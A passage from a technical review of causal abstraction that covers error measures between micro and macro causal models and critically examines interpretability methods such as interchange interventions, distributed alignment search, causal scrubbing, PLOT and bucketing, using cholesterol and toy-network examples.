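The paper compares the two distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and draws an outcome from one distribution on heads and from the other on tails. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the information, in bits, that the outcome gives about the toss, and the distance is its square root. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The error of a macro model is the largest distance over all its interventions, including doing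 nothing.

By this measure, a macro model that predicts 0.609 has no error under natural weights. The paper suggests that realisations with very different effects should lead to a large error, but here the averaging completely hides the difference. With the weights produced by the drug that raises HDL in 90% of patients, the mixture is 0.17, and its Jensen–Shannon distance from 0.609 is about 0.39. Changing the prediction to 0.17 would make the model right about the drug but wrong about untreated people with a medium total, whose rate is 0.609.

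Beckers and colleagues' error measure requires a distance between macro states. *Compositional Abstraction Error* objects that the modeller must then decide how much each macro variable matters just after inventing it. Someone who knows the task well enough to decide could instead check whether the macro model recommends good actions. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open on purpose, because one researcher may care about errors in height and another about errors in gender.

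The Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't require this choice, but it ignores how far apart two values are. If a room is certain to be at 20°C, predicting 21°C with certainty gives the maximum error of 1, and so does predicting 50°C with certainty. The distance is therefore a poor measure when small errors are harmless, though it is a reasonable default when nobody knows what the macro model will be used for.

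### Stacking one abstraction on another

Modellers often simplify in steps and check each new model only against the previous one. The main result of *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* is that this is safe with its measure. If a transformation f takes the original model to a simpler one, and g takes that to a simpler one still, then

error(f followed by g) ≤ error(f) + error(g).

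Some common measures give no such guarantee. In the paper's example, two air conditioners with settings from 1 to 100 influence a temperature that also runs from 1 to 100. The first simplification removes one air conditioner's influence, and the next removes the other's. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence with both air conditioners set to 100, and the paper's overall error.

| Models compared | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Jensen–Shannon error |
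|---|---|---|
| Original and first simplification | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| First and second simplification | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Original and second simplification | 1.52 | 0.37 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two steps add up to 0.61, less than half the overall divergence. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above 1, while the final model gives 1.2% by the paper's formulas (the paper prints 0.01%). The paper also shows that the overall divergence can be arbitrarily large even when each step's divergence is arbitrarily small. The overall Jensen–Shannon error is below 0.42, the sum of the two steps' errors.

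The guarantee requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and doesn't grow when two distributions pass through the same process. A distance between states can fail the second requirement. Beckers and colleagues find that, under their measure, an exact abstraction followed by an approximation with error α has a total error of at most α. If the approximation comes first, the bound is kα, where k is the most that the abstraction map stretches the distance between the two micro models' predictions. For example, an error of 0.1 mg/dL in LDL can move a patient from "low" to "high". If those categories are one unit apart, the map has stretched the error tenfold.

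*Compositional Abstraction Error* also argues, informally, that the sum rule extends to errors relative to reality. One could measure these errors with a game in which one player either carries out an intervention or simulates it with the model, and another player judges from the outcome which it was. If a model's Jensen–Shannon distance from reality, measured this way, is 0.1, and a simplification of the model has an error of 0.2, the simplified model is at most 0.3 from reality. This holds only if people carry out the macro interventions with the weights in the kernel, so a clinic that switches drugs can't rely on the bound.

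### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to restrict the allowed interventions, for example to drugs that raise HDL. The resulting prediction of 0.1 is wrong for people who already have medium total cholesterol. Making the unwanted realisation rare is a weaker repair than excluding it. If 1% of patients still reach a medium total through LDL, the expected error is 0.007 but the worst-case error is 0.7.

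Another repair is to add a second macro variable, such as whether HDL is high. Together, the total and this variable predict heart disease exactly. But they have four possible combinations, as many as HDL and LDL, so the macro model no longer simplifies the cause. The total and the new variable also can't be set independently, because HDL can't be high when the total is low.

In larger systems, adding a second variable to a macro model can still leave it much simpler than the micro model. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* simulates neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar in the image makes them produce a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes them produce a rhythm with probability 0.8. Knowing only whether there is a vertical bar isn't enough to predict the pulse, because its probability is 0.8 with a horizontal bar and 0 without one. Recording whether each bar is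 present removes this ambiguity and still takes only two yes-or-no variables instead of the whole image.

A modeller can also report an interval. For the interval from 0.1 to 0.8, the half-width of 0.35 is the smallest worst-case error that any single prediction can achieve, and the midpoint, 0.45, achieves it. Any later calculation must use both endpoints, and its result may be a wider interval.

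### Regrouping the micro states by their effects

The remaining repair is to change the macro variable itself. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* puts two micro states of the cause, i₁ and i₂, in the same causal class if setting either one gives the same distribution over the micro states j of the effect:

P(j | do(i₁)) = P(j | do(i₂)) for every j.

It similarly groups two states of the effect together if they are equally likely under every intervention on the cause. The result is the coarsest description that loses no information about what the cause does to the effect.

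With the original cholesterol numbers, exact regrouping merges none of the four states, because they lead to different heart disease rates (0.4, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.3). In Spirtes and Scheines's second example, the classes are exactly low, medium and high total cholesterol.

A modeller who tolerates differences of up to 0.1 gets a more useful result with the original numbers.

| Class | Micro states | Rates | Prediction | Largest error |
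|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both or neither high | low HDL and low LDL; high HDL and high LDL | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Only HDL high | high HDL, low LDL | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Only LDL high | low HDL, high LDL | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The new variable merges low and high totals and splits medium ones. It has three values, as total cholesterol does, but its worst-case error is 0.05 instead of 0.35. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) describes total cholesterol as too high-level a variable. In this model, its error comes from merging the two states that differ most, not from the number of values it has.

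Doctors can't compute the new variable from a patient's total cholesterol, so they would have to measure HDL and LDL separately. The variable is also specific to heart disease. It merges the state where HDL and LDL are both low with the state where both are high, even though Disease 1 affects 20% of people in the first state and 90% in the second. Chalupka accepts this dependence on the task and rejects the idea that one true set of macro variables exists for every task.

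Tolerances can also make the grouping arbitrary. With a tolerance of 0.2, a state with a rate of 0.3 can share a class with a state at 0.1 or one at 0.4, but those two are too far apart to be grouped together. The modeller has to choose which one the 0.3 state joins.

### Learning macro variables from data

Researchers usually have to estimate the effects of micro interventions before they can group the interventions by effect. The algorithm in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* uses experimental data to estimate how likely each outcome is under each micro intervention, then clusters the interventions with similar effects. By design, it first produces too many clusters, then merges those whose effects differ by less than a threshold.

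In the simulated experiment with 10,000 images, the algorithm recovered the four combinations of bars and the four combinations of pulse and rhythm. Half of the 100 neurons sometimes produced a rhythm unrelated to the images, and the algorithm correctly ignored this rhythm. Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each true class in two.

Experiments are expensive, so the paper also shows how to use observations to reduce the number needed. The method first groups micro states that predict the same outcomes, then tests at least one state from each group by experiment and merges the groups that have the same effects. The paper proves that the observational groups never need splitting, apart from coincidences of probability zero. They may need merging, however. For example, high and low barometer readings predict different weather, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect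 the weather, so the two readings belong in one causal class.

In the climate data, the method found a temperature state that matches what people call El Niño, but Chalupka presents the causal relation as a hypothesis because nobody can carry out the experiments. Useful macro variables also aren't guaranteed to exist. The causal classes may be barely coarser than the micro states, as in the cholesterol model.

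#### Coarser graphs

Other methods group variables instead of values. *Coarsening Causal DAG Models* (Madaleno, Misra and Markham, 2026) groups variables that respond to the same interventions. Its algorithm, RePaRe, starts with all the variables in one group and splits a group whenever a statistical test indicates that an intervention affects some members but not others. It then tests which groups influence which. The user doesn't need to know which variables each intervention targets.

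RePaRe was tested on 20 variables from a light tunnel, a physical device with coloured lights, polarising filters and sensors, whose true causal graph is known. When it treated each intervention separately, it recovered the correct groups and 80% of the arrows between them, with no false arrows, in 0.13 seconds. When it pooled similar interventions, it found only half the arrows. Three methods that attempt the harder task of learning the full graph scored lower on arrows and took between 0.43 and 536 seconds.

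RePaRe's groups depend on which experiments researchers run. If they only vary a diet that changes both HDL and LDL, RePaRe can't separate the two, but an experiment that changes HDL alone would split them. The method also needs more than 10,000 samples per experiment for simulated systems of over 50 variables. Grouping HDL and LDL loses no information until someone replaces them with a single macro variable, such as their total, and RePaRe doesn't measure the error this introduces.

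#### Macro variables from micro data alone

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) learns both the macro variables and the causal relations between them. It assumes that the micro variables influence one another only through a few hidden factors, which become the macro variables. For the factors to be recoverable, each needs two "anchors": a micro variable that influences that factor and no other, and a micro variable that is influenced by that factor and no other.

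Saulus and colleagues measure error as the average distance between the two models' macro-level results, over a distribution of micro interventions and contexts. Unlike the expected error of Beckers and colleagues, this measure also averages over the macro interventions, so it can be low even when one prediction is badly wrong, if many others are good. Saulus and colleagues prove that their training objective bounds this error if the learned functions don't change too abruptly.

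In simulations where at least some of the mechanisms were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Randomly mixed versions of the factors scored between 0.58 and 0.70 in the set-ups for which the paper gives a comparison, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. When all the mechanisms were non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63. The method also requires the correct number of factors to be specified in advance.

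Saulus and colleagues then applied the method to five small neural networks trained to tell whether a number is divisible by 6. They used it to extract three factors from the activations of 96 neurons. To score how well the factors matched different concepts, they used a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and also detects non-linear relationships. The average score was 0.72 for relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. Divisibility by 3 scored only 0.32, so the networks may solve the problem in some other way. These scores measure association, and the paper does not establish whether changing a factor inside a network would change its answer as the macro model predicts.

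## Macro interventions on neural networks

A researcher can find out what a factor inside a neural network does by changing it and running the network again. *Causal Abstraction* (2025) points out that researchers can measure and set every variable in a network exactly, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. But they still have to choose which micro intervention counts as setting a macro variable.

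A trained network can serve as the micro model because it is a set of equations. Its variables are its activations, the numbers its units compute on the way from input to output. The equations contain no randomness, so the input determines every activation and takes the place of the unobserved causes in earlier examples. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, attributes all the randomness to the researcher's sampling of inputs and interventions.

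The macro model is a short algorithm that the researcher thinks the network carries out. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for such algorithms. An alignment links the macro model to the network by assigning a group of activations to each macro variable and mapping each state of that group to a value of the variable, so it serves as an abstraction map.

### An interchange intervention step by step

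A toy network has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. The proposed algorithm computes S, which is 1 if at least one of a and b is 1, and outputs 1 if S and c are both 1. The network instead stores h = a + b, passes the product ab along a second path, and outputs 1 when c = 1 and h − ab = 1. When a and b are both 1, h is 2, and subtracting ab gives 1. The network therefore gives the same output as the algorithm on all eight input combinations.

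Suppose a researcher has noticed h but not the second path, and proposes that h stores S. Under this alignment, h = 0 counts as S = 0, while h = 1 and h = 2 both count as S = 1. An interchange intervention, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in papers of 2020 and 2021, tests the proposal as follows:

1. Choose a base input, such as a = 0, b = 0, c = 1. The network outputs 0.
2. Choose a source input, such as a = 1, b = 0, c = 1. Run the network on it and record h, which is 1.
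3. Run the network on the base again, but replace h with the recorded value. The second path still carries the base's ab, which is 0. Now h − ab = 1, so the network outputs 1.
4. Do the same in the algorithm. Take S = 1 from the source and c = 1 from the base, which gives an output of 1.
5. Compare the outputs. Here they match.

When the source is a = b = 1, the algorithm again predicts 1, because S is still 1. But the recorded h is now 2, so h − ab = 2 and the network outputs 0. Both sources realise the same macro intervention, setting S to 1, but they do so in different ways that produce opposite results.

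### Source inputs and realisation weights

Researchers usually sample many base and source inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the outputs match. The table shows the network's output for every source with S = 1 when the base has c = 1.

| Source | h copied in | Output if the base has ab = 0 | Output if the base has ab = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
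| a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the researcher draws uniformly from these three sources, h is 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3. These are the realisation weights for setting S to 1. They are also the natural weights, because they match how often each value of h occurs among inputs with S = 1. Three quarters of uniformly drawn bases have ab = 0, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts, in

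3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12

of cases, or about 58%.

Now suppose that a and b are both 1 in only 5% of the bases and 5% of the sources with S = 1. The share of matches becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, although the network and the algorithm have not changed. Changing only the sources, and therefore the realisation weights, raises the share from 0.583 to 0.725, and changing the bases as well raises it to 0.905.

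With uniform bases, the share of matches is 3/4 − v/2, where v is the weight on h = 2. This share can range from 1/4 to 3/4, depending on which sources the researcher chooses. The choice of sources doesn't matter when S is set to 0, because the only realisation is h = 0, and the network then always outputs 0, as predicted.

Asiaee writes scores of this kind as averages over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, and notes that changing the distribution changes the claim. For an interchange intervention, the distribution of sources determines how often the test sets S to 1 instead of 0, and which values of h it uses to set S to 1. If a researcher reports only that the sources were "random", the reader has to work out both from the dataset.

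Some experiments use one source per base. In activation patching, a researcher runs the network on a "corrupted" prompt and copies in an activation from a "clean" one. The recovery score is the share of the difference between the clean and corrupted results that the patch restores:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

In the toy network, let the corrupted input be a = b = 0 with c = 1. Patching h from the clean input a = 1, b = 0 restores the output of 1, a recovery of 100%, while patching it from the clean input a = b = 1 gives zero recovery. Each experiment puts all the weight on a single realisation, so we can't tell from either one alone that the two realisations have different effects.

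### Testing every source

When a network has few possible inputs, a researcher can try them all instead of choosing how to weight them. *Causal Abstraction* does this with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm checks each pair separately for a match, then compares the two results.

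The paper builds a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm. Four neurons in its first hidden layer correspond to the first check, and another four to the second. With three shapes and four positions there are 81 inputs, which give 81² = 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 81³ = 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources. The first pair doesn't match in 54 of the 81 inputs, so an intervention that sets the first check to "no match" has 54 possible sources. The network agrees with the algorithm in every case, so the result is the same however these sources are weighted.

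The researcher only has to specify which neurons belong to each check. The inputs determine the rest of the alignment, since each activation is assigned the macro value that the algorithm has on the input that produced it. This construction fails when the same activation comes from inputs with different macro values. For example, if someone proposed that h in the toy network stores a, then h = 1 would have to count as both a = 1 (from the input a = 1, b = 0) and a = 0 (from a = 0, b = 1), so no abstraction can hold under this alignment. The construction also leaves the macro value undefined for activations that no input produces.

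*Causal Abstraction* defines interchange intervention accuracy as an average under a probability distribution that the researcher chooses. It is one minus the expected error, where the error is 0 when the outputs match and 1 when they don't. If the base and source are always the same input, copying the activation changes nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy, on which the toy network would score 100%.

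### Other ways of setting an activation

Researchers also replace activations in several other ways, each of which implies its own weights. The table shows these methods applied to h, with c = 1 and uniform inputs. The last column treats h as storing S.

| How the researcher sets h | Weights | Network outputs 1 | Algorithm outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy from sources with S = 1 | 2/3 on 1, 1/3 on 2 | 7/12 | always |
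| Mean over inputs with S = 1 | all on 4/3 | never | undefined |
| Mean over all inputs | all on 1 | 3/4 | always |
| Resample from all inputs | 1/4 on 0, 1/2 on 1, 1/4 on 2 | 7/16 | 3/4 |
| Causal scrubbing, for bases with S = 1 | 2/3 on 1, 1/3 on 2 | 5/9 | always |

#### Mean replacement

Among inputs with S = 1, h averages (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3, a value that no input produces. If a researcher sets h to 4/3, h − ab is 4/3 or 1/3, never 1, so the network always outputs 0. The researcher might conclude that h has nothing to do with S = 1, even though copying real activations gives the predicted output in 7/12 of cases.

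The two results differ because mean replacement averages the activations and then runs the rest of the network once, whereas a mixture runs the rest of the network for each realisation and then averages the outputs. The order matters here because the toy network's output rule is nonlinear. Under the construction in *Causal Abstraction*, 4/3 has no macro value, so this mean replacement doesn't count as setting S.

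The result of mean replacement also depends on how the network treats states that never arise in ordinary use. Suppose the network output 1 whenever c = 1 and h − ab was at least one half. It would give the same answers as before on all eight inputs, but mean replacement would now give an output of 1 for three quarters of bases.

Researchers often replace an activation with its mean over all inputs to erase the information it carries. In the toy network that mean is 1, which counts as S = 1. The replacement would therefore set S to 1 rather than remove it from the computation, and the output for the base input a = b = 0 would change from 0 to 1.

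#### Resampling

Drawing h from a random input avoids values that the network never produces. In the macro model this is a soft intervention, which sets S to 1 with probability 3/4 and to 0 otherwise. When c = 1, the algorithm then outputs 1 in 75% of draws and the network in about 44%. The two give the same output in 11/16 of draws. This is higher than 7/12 only because a quarter of the draws have S = 0, for which they always agree.

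#### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, draws the replacement from inputs that agree with the base on the hypothesised variable. If h matters only through S, then swapping in h from another input with the same S shouldn't affect the output. This holds for bases with S = 0. Among bases with S = 1, two thirds have ab = 0 and keep their output of 1 when the new h is 1, and one third have ab = 1 and keep it when the new h is 2. The output survives in

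2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9

of cases.

Causal scrubbing is thus an interchange intervention that sets S to the value it already has. A base with a = b = 1 outputs 1, but it outputs 0 after receiving h = 1 from another input with S = 1. Similarly, the refused insurance claim could succeed after a random redraw even though the customer already had a cheap plan.

The full method also resamples whatever the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the hypothesis leaves out the second path, the value of ab comes from an unrelated input, and the output stays the same in 7/12 of cases.

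### Interchange abstraction

An interchange intervention copies only activations that the network has produced, so it tests less than a constructive abstraction requires. Lorenz and Tull formalize the difference by defining an interchange abstraction, in which each macro variable has its own separate group of activations. The researcher may replace the values of any subset of the macro variables with values from one or more sources. For every base and choice of sources, the network's result, translated to the macro level, must match the result of the corresponding intervention in the algorithm.

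They prove that this is constructive abstraction restricted to the states in which the values the researcher writes in come from running the network on the source inputs. If every macro value corresponds to some activation, an interchange abstraction is also an exact transformation between the interchange interventions at the two levels.

Suppose the researcher discovers the second path in the toy network and assigns both h and ab to S. Ordinary inputs produce only three states of this pair, so the restriction leaves any others untested.

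| State | h | ab | S if "h is at least 1" | S if "h − ab is 1" | Output when c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a = b = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From a = 1, b = 0 or a = 0, b = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| From a = b = 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set by hand | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Copying h and ab together makes every interchange match the algorithm under either rule for S, so both rules give an interchange abstraction. Only the second gives a constructive one, because the first assigns S = 1 to the state in the last row, where the network outputs 0. Interchange interventions on the pair cannot distinguish the two rules. This may not matter to someone explaining the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but it does matter to someone who plans to write new values into the network.

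When the researcher copied h alone, the network had produced every value of h, but often not in combination with the base's ab. No input produces either of the combinations that gave the wrong output (h = 2 with ab = 0, and h = 1 with ab = 1). The test was still fair to the algorithm, because the hypothesis was that h alone stores S, and if that were true, changing h would have been enough. The failures correctly point to a second path that carries part of the same information.

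### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep a macro variable in its own neuron and often spread it across many neurons, each of which also helps store other variables. *Causal Abstraction* gives an example with two binary inputs and two neurons that hold the inputs' values rotated by 20 degrees. The network outputs 1 if both inputs are 1. Suppose the base has inputs 0 and 1, the source has inputs 1 and 1, and we want to set the first input's stored value in the base to 1. Copying the first neuron's activation from the source fails because that neuron also contains some of the second input. The network then computes a total of about 2.2 and outputs 0, because its rule for outputting 1 requires a total of exactly 2. Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees, copying the first coordinate and then reapplying the original rotation gives the correct output of 1.

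Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such a rotation. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions. Training then adjusts the rotation until swapping that many rotated coordinates between base and source gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, write the swap as

new activation = base + W Wᵀ (source − base),

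where the columns of W are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the chosen subspace. The product W Wᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in the subspace. In every other direction, the activation keeps its base value.

Let h and ab be two coordinates of one layer in the toy network. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to h − ab and another proportional to h + ab. DAS could swap the first and leave the second unchanged. The next table gives the resulting values of (h, ab).

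| Base | Before | After setting S to 1 | After setting S to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = b = 0 | (0, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| a = 1, b = 0 or a = 0, b = 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| a = b = 1 | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The output depends only on c and on whether h − ab is 1, so the network matches the algorithm every time. For a given base, all sources with S = 1 lead to the same state, so it no longer matters how often the researcher samples each one. The realisation now depends on the base, because h + ab keeps its base value. This resembles the rule for counterfactuals that keeps the hidden component fixed, and it has the same advantage that setting S to the value it already has changes nothing.

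DAS can create states that no input produces. The product ab is never negative in ordinary use, but it becomes −0.5 when the intervention sets S to 1 in the base a = b = 0. Many networks turn negative values into zero between layers. If the toy network did that to ab before subtracting it, its eight ordinary outputs would not change, but h − ab would be 0.5 and this intervention would fail. If bases are drawn uniformly, the share of matches for setting S to 1 would fall from 100% to 75%.

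*Causal Abstraction* reports that DAS succeeds on a network trained to do the hierarchical equality task. Nothing in the network's weights indicates whether it uses the algorithm, but the paper finds a rotation under which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Lorenz and Tull observe that earlier work on DAS defined the interventions but not the kind of abstraction they test. Their own definition first applies a reversible change of coordinates to the network, then requires a constructive or an interchange abstraction. They prove that the constructive version is always a strong abstraction in Beckers and Halpern's sense.

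A search over many rotations may also find one that matches for reasons unrelated to how the network normally works. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe alignment with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for showing that the network implements it.

### Finding the activations with PLOT

DAS also needs to know where to look. A researcher who doesn't know which layer stores a variable has to train rotations for every layer and several numbers of dimensions. The method that Chang and colleagues propose, PLOT (progressive localization via optimal transport), narrows the search by comparing effects on the output. It has four steps:

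1. For many pairs of base and source inputs, swap each macro variable in the algorithm and record how the output changes. Do the same for each candidate site in the network, such as a neuron, a group of directions or a whole layer. The combined changes are the variable's or site's signature.
2. Match variables to sites with similar signatures. Optimal transport treats the variables as piles of sand and the sites as holes, and finds the cheapest way to move the sand. The cost of each move grows with the difference between the two signatures. A variant for large searches allows irrelevant holes to stay nearly empty.
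3. For each variable, keep the K sites that received the most sand. Use a separate set of pairs to choose K and an overall strength λ.
4. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

The amounts of sand determine how far each site moves towards its source value. They apply to every source and are not realisation weights. If two neurons receive equal amounts and λ is 1, each moves halfway from its base value to its source value. They reach their source values only if λ is 2. Like mean replacement, PLOT can therefore set activations to values that no input produces.

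In the progressive version, PLOT first matches variables to whole layers or time steps, then repeats the matching inside the ones it selected. It can also hand the selected layer to DAS, which then learns a rotation only there. Chang and colleagues tried these options on three tasks:

- **Hierarchical equality.** The candidate sites were the 48 hidden neurons of a small network.
- **Binary addition.** A recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, added two 4-bit numbers. The macro variables were the digits carried from one column to the next.
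- **Multiple-choice questions.** Gemma-2-2B, a small language model that Google released in 2024, answered questions about colours. The macro variables were the position of the right answer and its letter.

The PLOT-only results on the last two tasks use the two-stage search and principal components, which are the directions in which a layer's activations vary most. "Masking" is an older method that learns which of these directions to swap.

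| Task | Method | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | PLOT | 0.993 | 3.9 seconds |
| | DAS | 0.997 | 184 seconds |
| Binary addition | PLOT | 0.936 | 20 seconds |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.991 | 15 seconds |
| | DAS | 0.991 | 55 seconds |
| Multiple choice | PLOT | 0.861 | 68 minutes |
| | PLOT, then DAS | 0.875 | 25 minutes |
| | Masking | 0.857 | 15 minutes |
| | DAS | 0.896 | 510 minutes |

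PLOT is most useful as a guide for DAS. On the multiple-choice task, combining the two took about a twentieth of the time of a full search and lost two percentage points of accuracy. PLOT alone took more than four times as long as masking and did no better, within the variation between runs. These accuracies are averages over two variables, and PLOT alone beat DAS on only one of them. It scored 0.958 on the answer's letter, where DAS scored 0.870, but only 0.764 on the answer's position, where DAS scored 0.922.

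The choice of directions made a large difference. In binary addition, swapping blocks of ordinary neurons instead of principal components reduced PLOT's accuracy from 0.936 to 0.792. Searching in stages helped most in the language model. With blocks of neurons, matching all 26 layers at once gave an accuracy of 0.596, while selecting a layer first gave 0.833.

Chang and colleagues also had to choose a distribution of sources. For binary addition, they gave equal weight to pairs in which the source changes the carried digit and pairs in which it doesn't. Like causal scrubbing, the second kind tests whether swapping in a different realisation of the same macro value leaves the output unchanged. In the toy network, copying h would pass that test in 5/9 of cases when S is 1 and always when S is 0, so even on these pairs, the score would depend on how often the researcher drew each value of S.

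## Reading an accuracy averaged over many interventions

The toy network has eight inputs and therefore 64 pairs of a base and a source. Copying h gives the output the algorithm predicts for 54 of them, an interchange intervention accuracy of 84%. One can say in advance exactly which 10 pairs will fail, but a reader who saw only the accuracy might conclude that the hypothesis "h stores S" is roughly right and fails now and then.

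Half of the pairs can't fail, because their base has c = 0 and so the network and the algorithm both output 0 whatever happens to h. The table shows the number of successes among the other 32.

| Value of h copied in | What it counts as | Base has ab = 0 | Base has ab = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S = 0 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| 1 | S = 1 | 12 of 12 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | S = 1 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 2 |

The toy network's accuracy in each cell is either 100% or 0%. A network that made random mistakes on 16% of pairs of every kind would also score 84%, but its errors might be acceptable noise. The toy network's errors show that the hypothesis leaves something out.

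A high average rules out total failure only in large groups. If the overall accuracy is A and a group makes up a share g of the pairs, the group's accuracy is at least 1 − (1 − A)/g, because at worst it contains all the failures. With an overall accuracy of 95%, a group with a fifth of the pairs must have an accuracy of at least 75%, but a group with a twentieth of them could have an accuracy of 0%.

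Researchers also calculate accuracy in different ways. Chang and colleagues average the accuracies of the macro variables. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Puyin, Tan and colleagues, 2026) counts a pair as a success only if the swap works for every variable. If two variables each have an accuracy of 90%, the first method gives a score of 90% and the second gives a score between 80% and 90%. For language models, Chang and colleagues count a match whenever the predicted token is the model's most likely one. A swap that cut that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 would still count as a success if no other token became more likely.

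### Dividing the inputs into buckets

Puyin and colleagues propose a way to find the inputs for which an explanation works. It has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that a failed swap isn't just an ordinary mistake by the network.
2. Find activations that seem to store the macro variable, using DAS or another method.
3. Swap those activations between every two inputs in a sample, in both directions. Connect two inputs if both swaps give the predicted output, then look for large sets of inputs in which at least 98% of the possible connections exist. These sets are the buckets, and a last bucket holds whatever remains.
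4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

Finding the largest set is too slow for big samples, so the search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and adds one input at a time.

In the toy network, 20 of the 28 possible connections between inputs exist. The largest fully connected set forms one bucket, which contains the six inputs where a and b aren't both 1. The other bucket contains the two inputs where a = b = 1. Every swap within a bucket works, but only 14 of the 24 swaps between buckets do. The buckets differ in the value of ab, which gives the researcher a reason to look for a path that carries ab.

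But the perfect score in the smaller bucket is weak evidence. S is always 1 there and h is always 2, so each swap replaces h with the value it already had. The larger bucket contains both values of S, so it tests whether changing h changes the output as predicted.

#### A logic task

Puyin and colleagues first tried the method on a GPT-2 Small model that they had trained to compute (o₁ and o₂) or o₃, where each o is a comparison between two tokens that is true about half the time. Their first macro model had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found a place in the seventh layer that matched this variable with an accuracy of about 0.78.

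Bucketing separated the inputs by whether "o₁ and o₂" is true. When it is false, the answer is o₃, so a place that stores only o₃ can be mistaken for one that stores the answer. If the place stored only o₃, a swap would succeed whenever o₃ is true in the source, and otherwise whenever the base and source agree on "o₁ and o₂". The expected accuracy would then be 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8 ≈ 0.81, which is consistent with the observed accuracy.

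They then added "o₁ and o₂" to the macro model as a variable and repeated the procedure at an earlier place in the network that partly matched this variable. The new buckets differed in o₁. Starting from the answer alone, two rounds recovered the whole formula. Puyin and colleagues conclude that the network uses this formula rather than the equivalent (o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃). They report searching for the parts of the recovered formula but not for "o₁ or o₃", so the comparison is incomplete.

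#### Two tasks with pretrained models

The next test gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct prompts that list ten people who each fill a container ("John fills a cup with beer") and then ask who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model looks up the answer by its position in the list. Among 512 correctly answered prompts, only 24% of the possible connections existed. The good bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three people or the last one, which matches a pattern earlier researchers found by inspecting each position.

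Sorting new prompts by position alone gave 90% accuracy within the good bucket. A classifier reached 98% using features from a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a few active features from a large learned set. A classifier can also raise its bucket's accuracy by admitting fewer inputs, so a reader needs to know the bucket's size as well as its accuracy.

In the last test, a variant of DAS searched Llama-3.1-8B for a part of its activations that stores the language spoken in a city but not the city's country, continent or time zone. The accuracy on new pairs was 14.3%. Bucketing found one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an accuracy of about 98%, while the remaining cities had very low accuracy.

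These two high scores have the same weakness as the toy network's smaller bucket. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so success shows only that the swap does no damage. Puyin and colleagues therefore conclude that the activations they found separate a few large language groups and don't represent language in general.

The method needs a task and a candidate explanation to start from. Most hypotheses in these tests had a single variable, and with several interacting variables, errors may accumulate until no large bucket remains.

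### Certificates for a stated distribution

Researchers can't try every pair of prompts in a language model, so they usually test a few thousand and report the average. Asiaee treats this average as an estimate of

θ = E[Y(X, I)],

where X is an input and I an intervention, each drawn from a stated distribution, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. For interchange intervention accuracy, Y is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't.

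If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the sample average lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. For 5,000 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.019. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance to stop at an average that is high by luck.

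Asiaee's simplest remedy is to spread the permitted chance of error, δ = 5%, over all possible stopping points. Stopping after n tests gets a share of 6δ/(π²n²), and these shares add up to δ. The margin after 5,000 tests grows to 0.046, but the researcher can stop at any time, for any reason.

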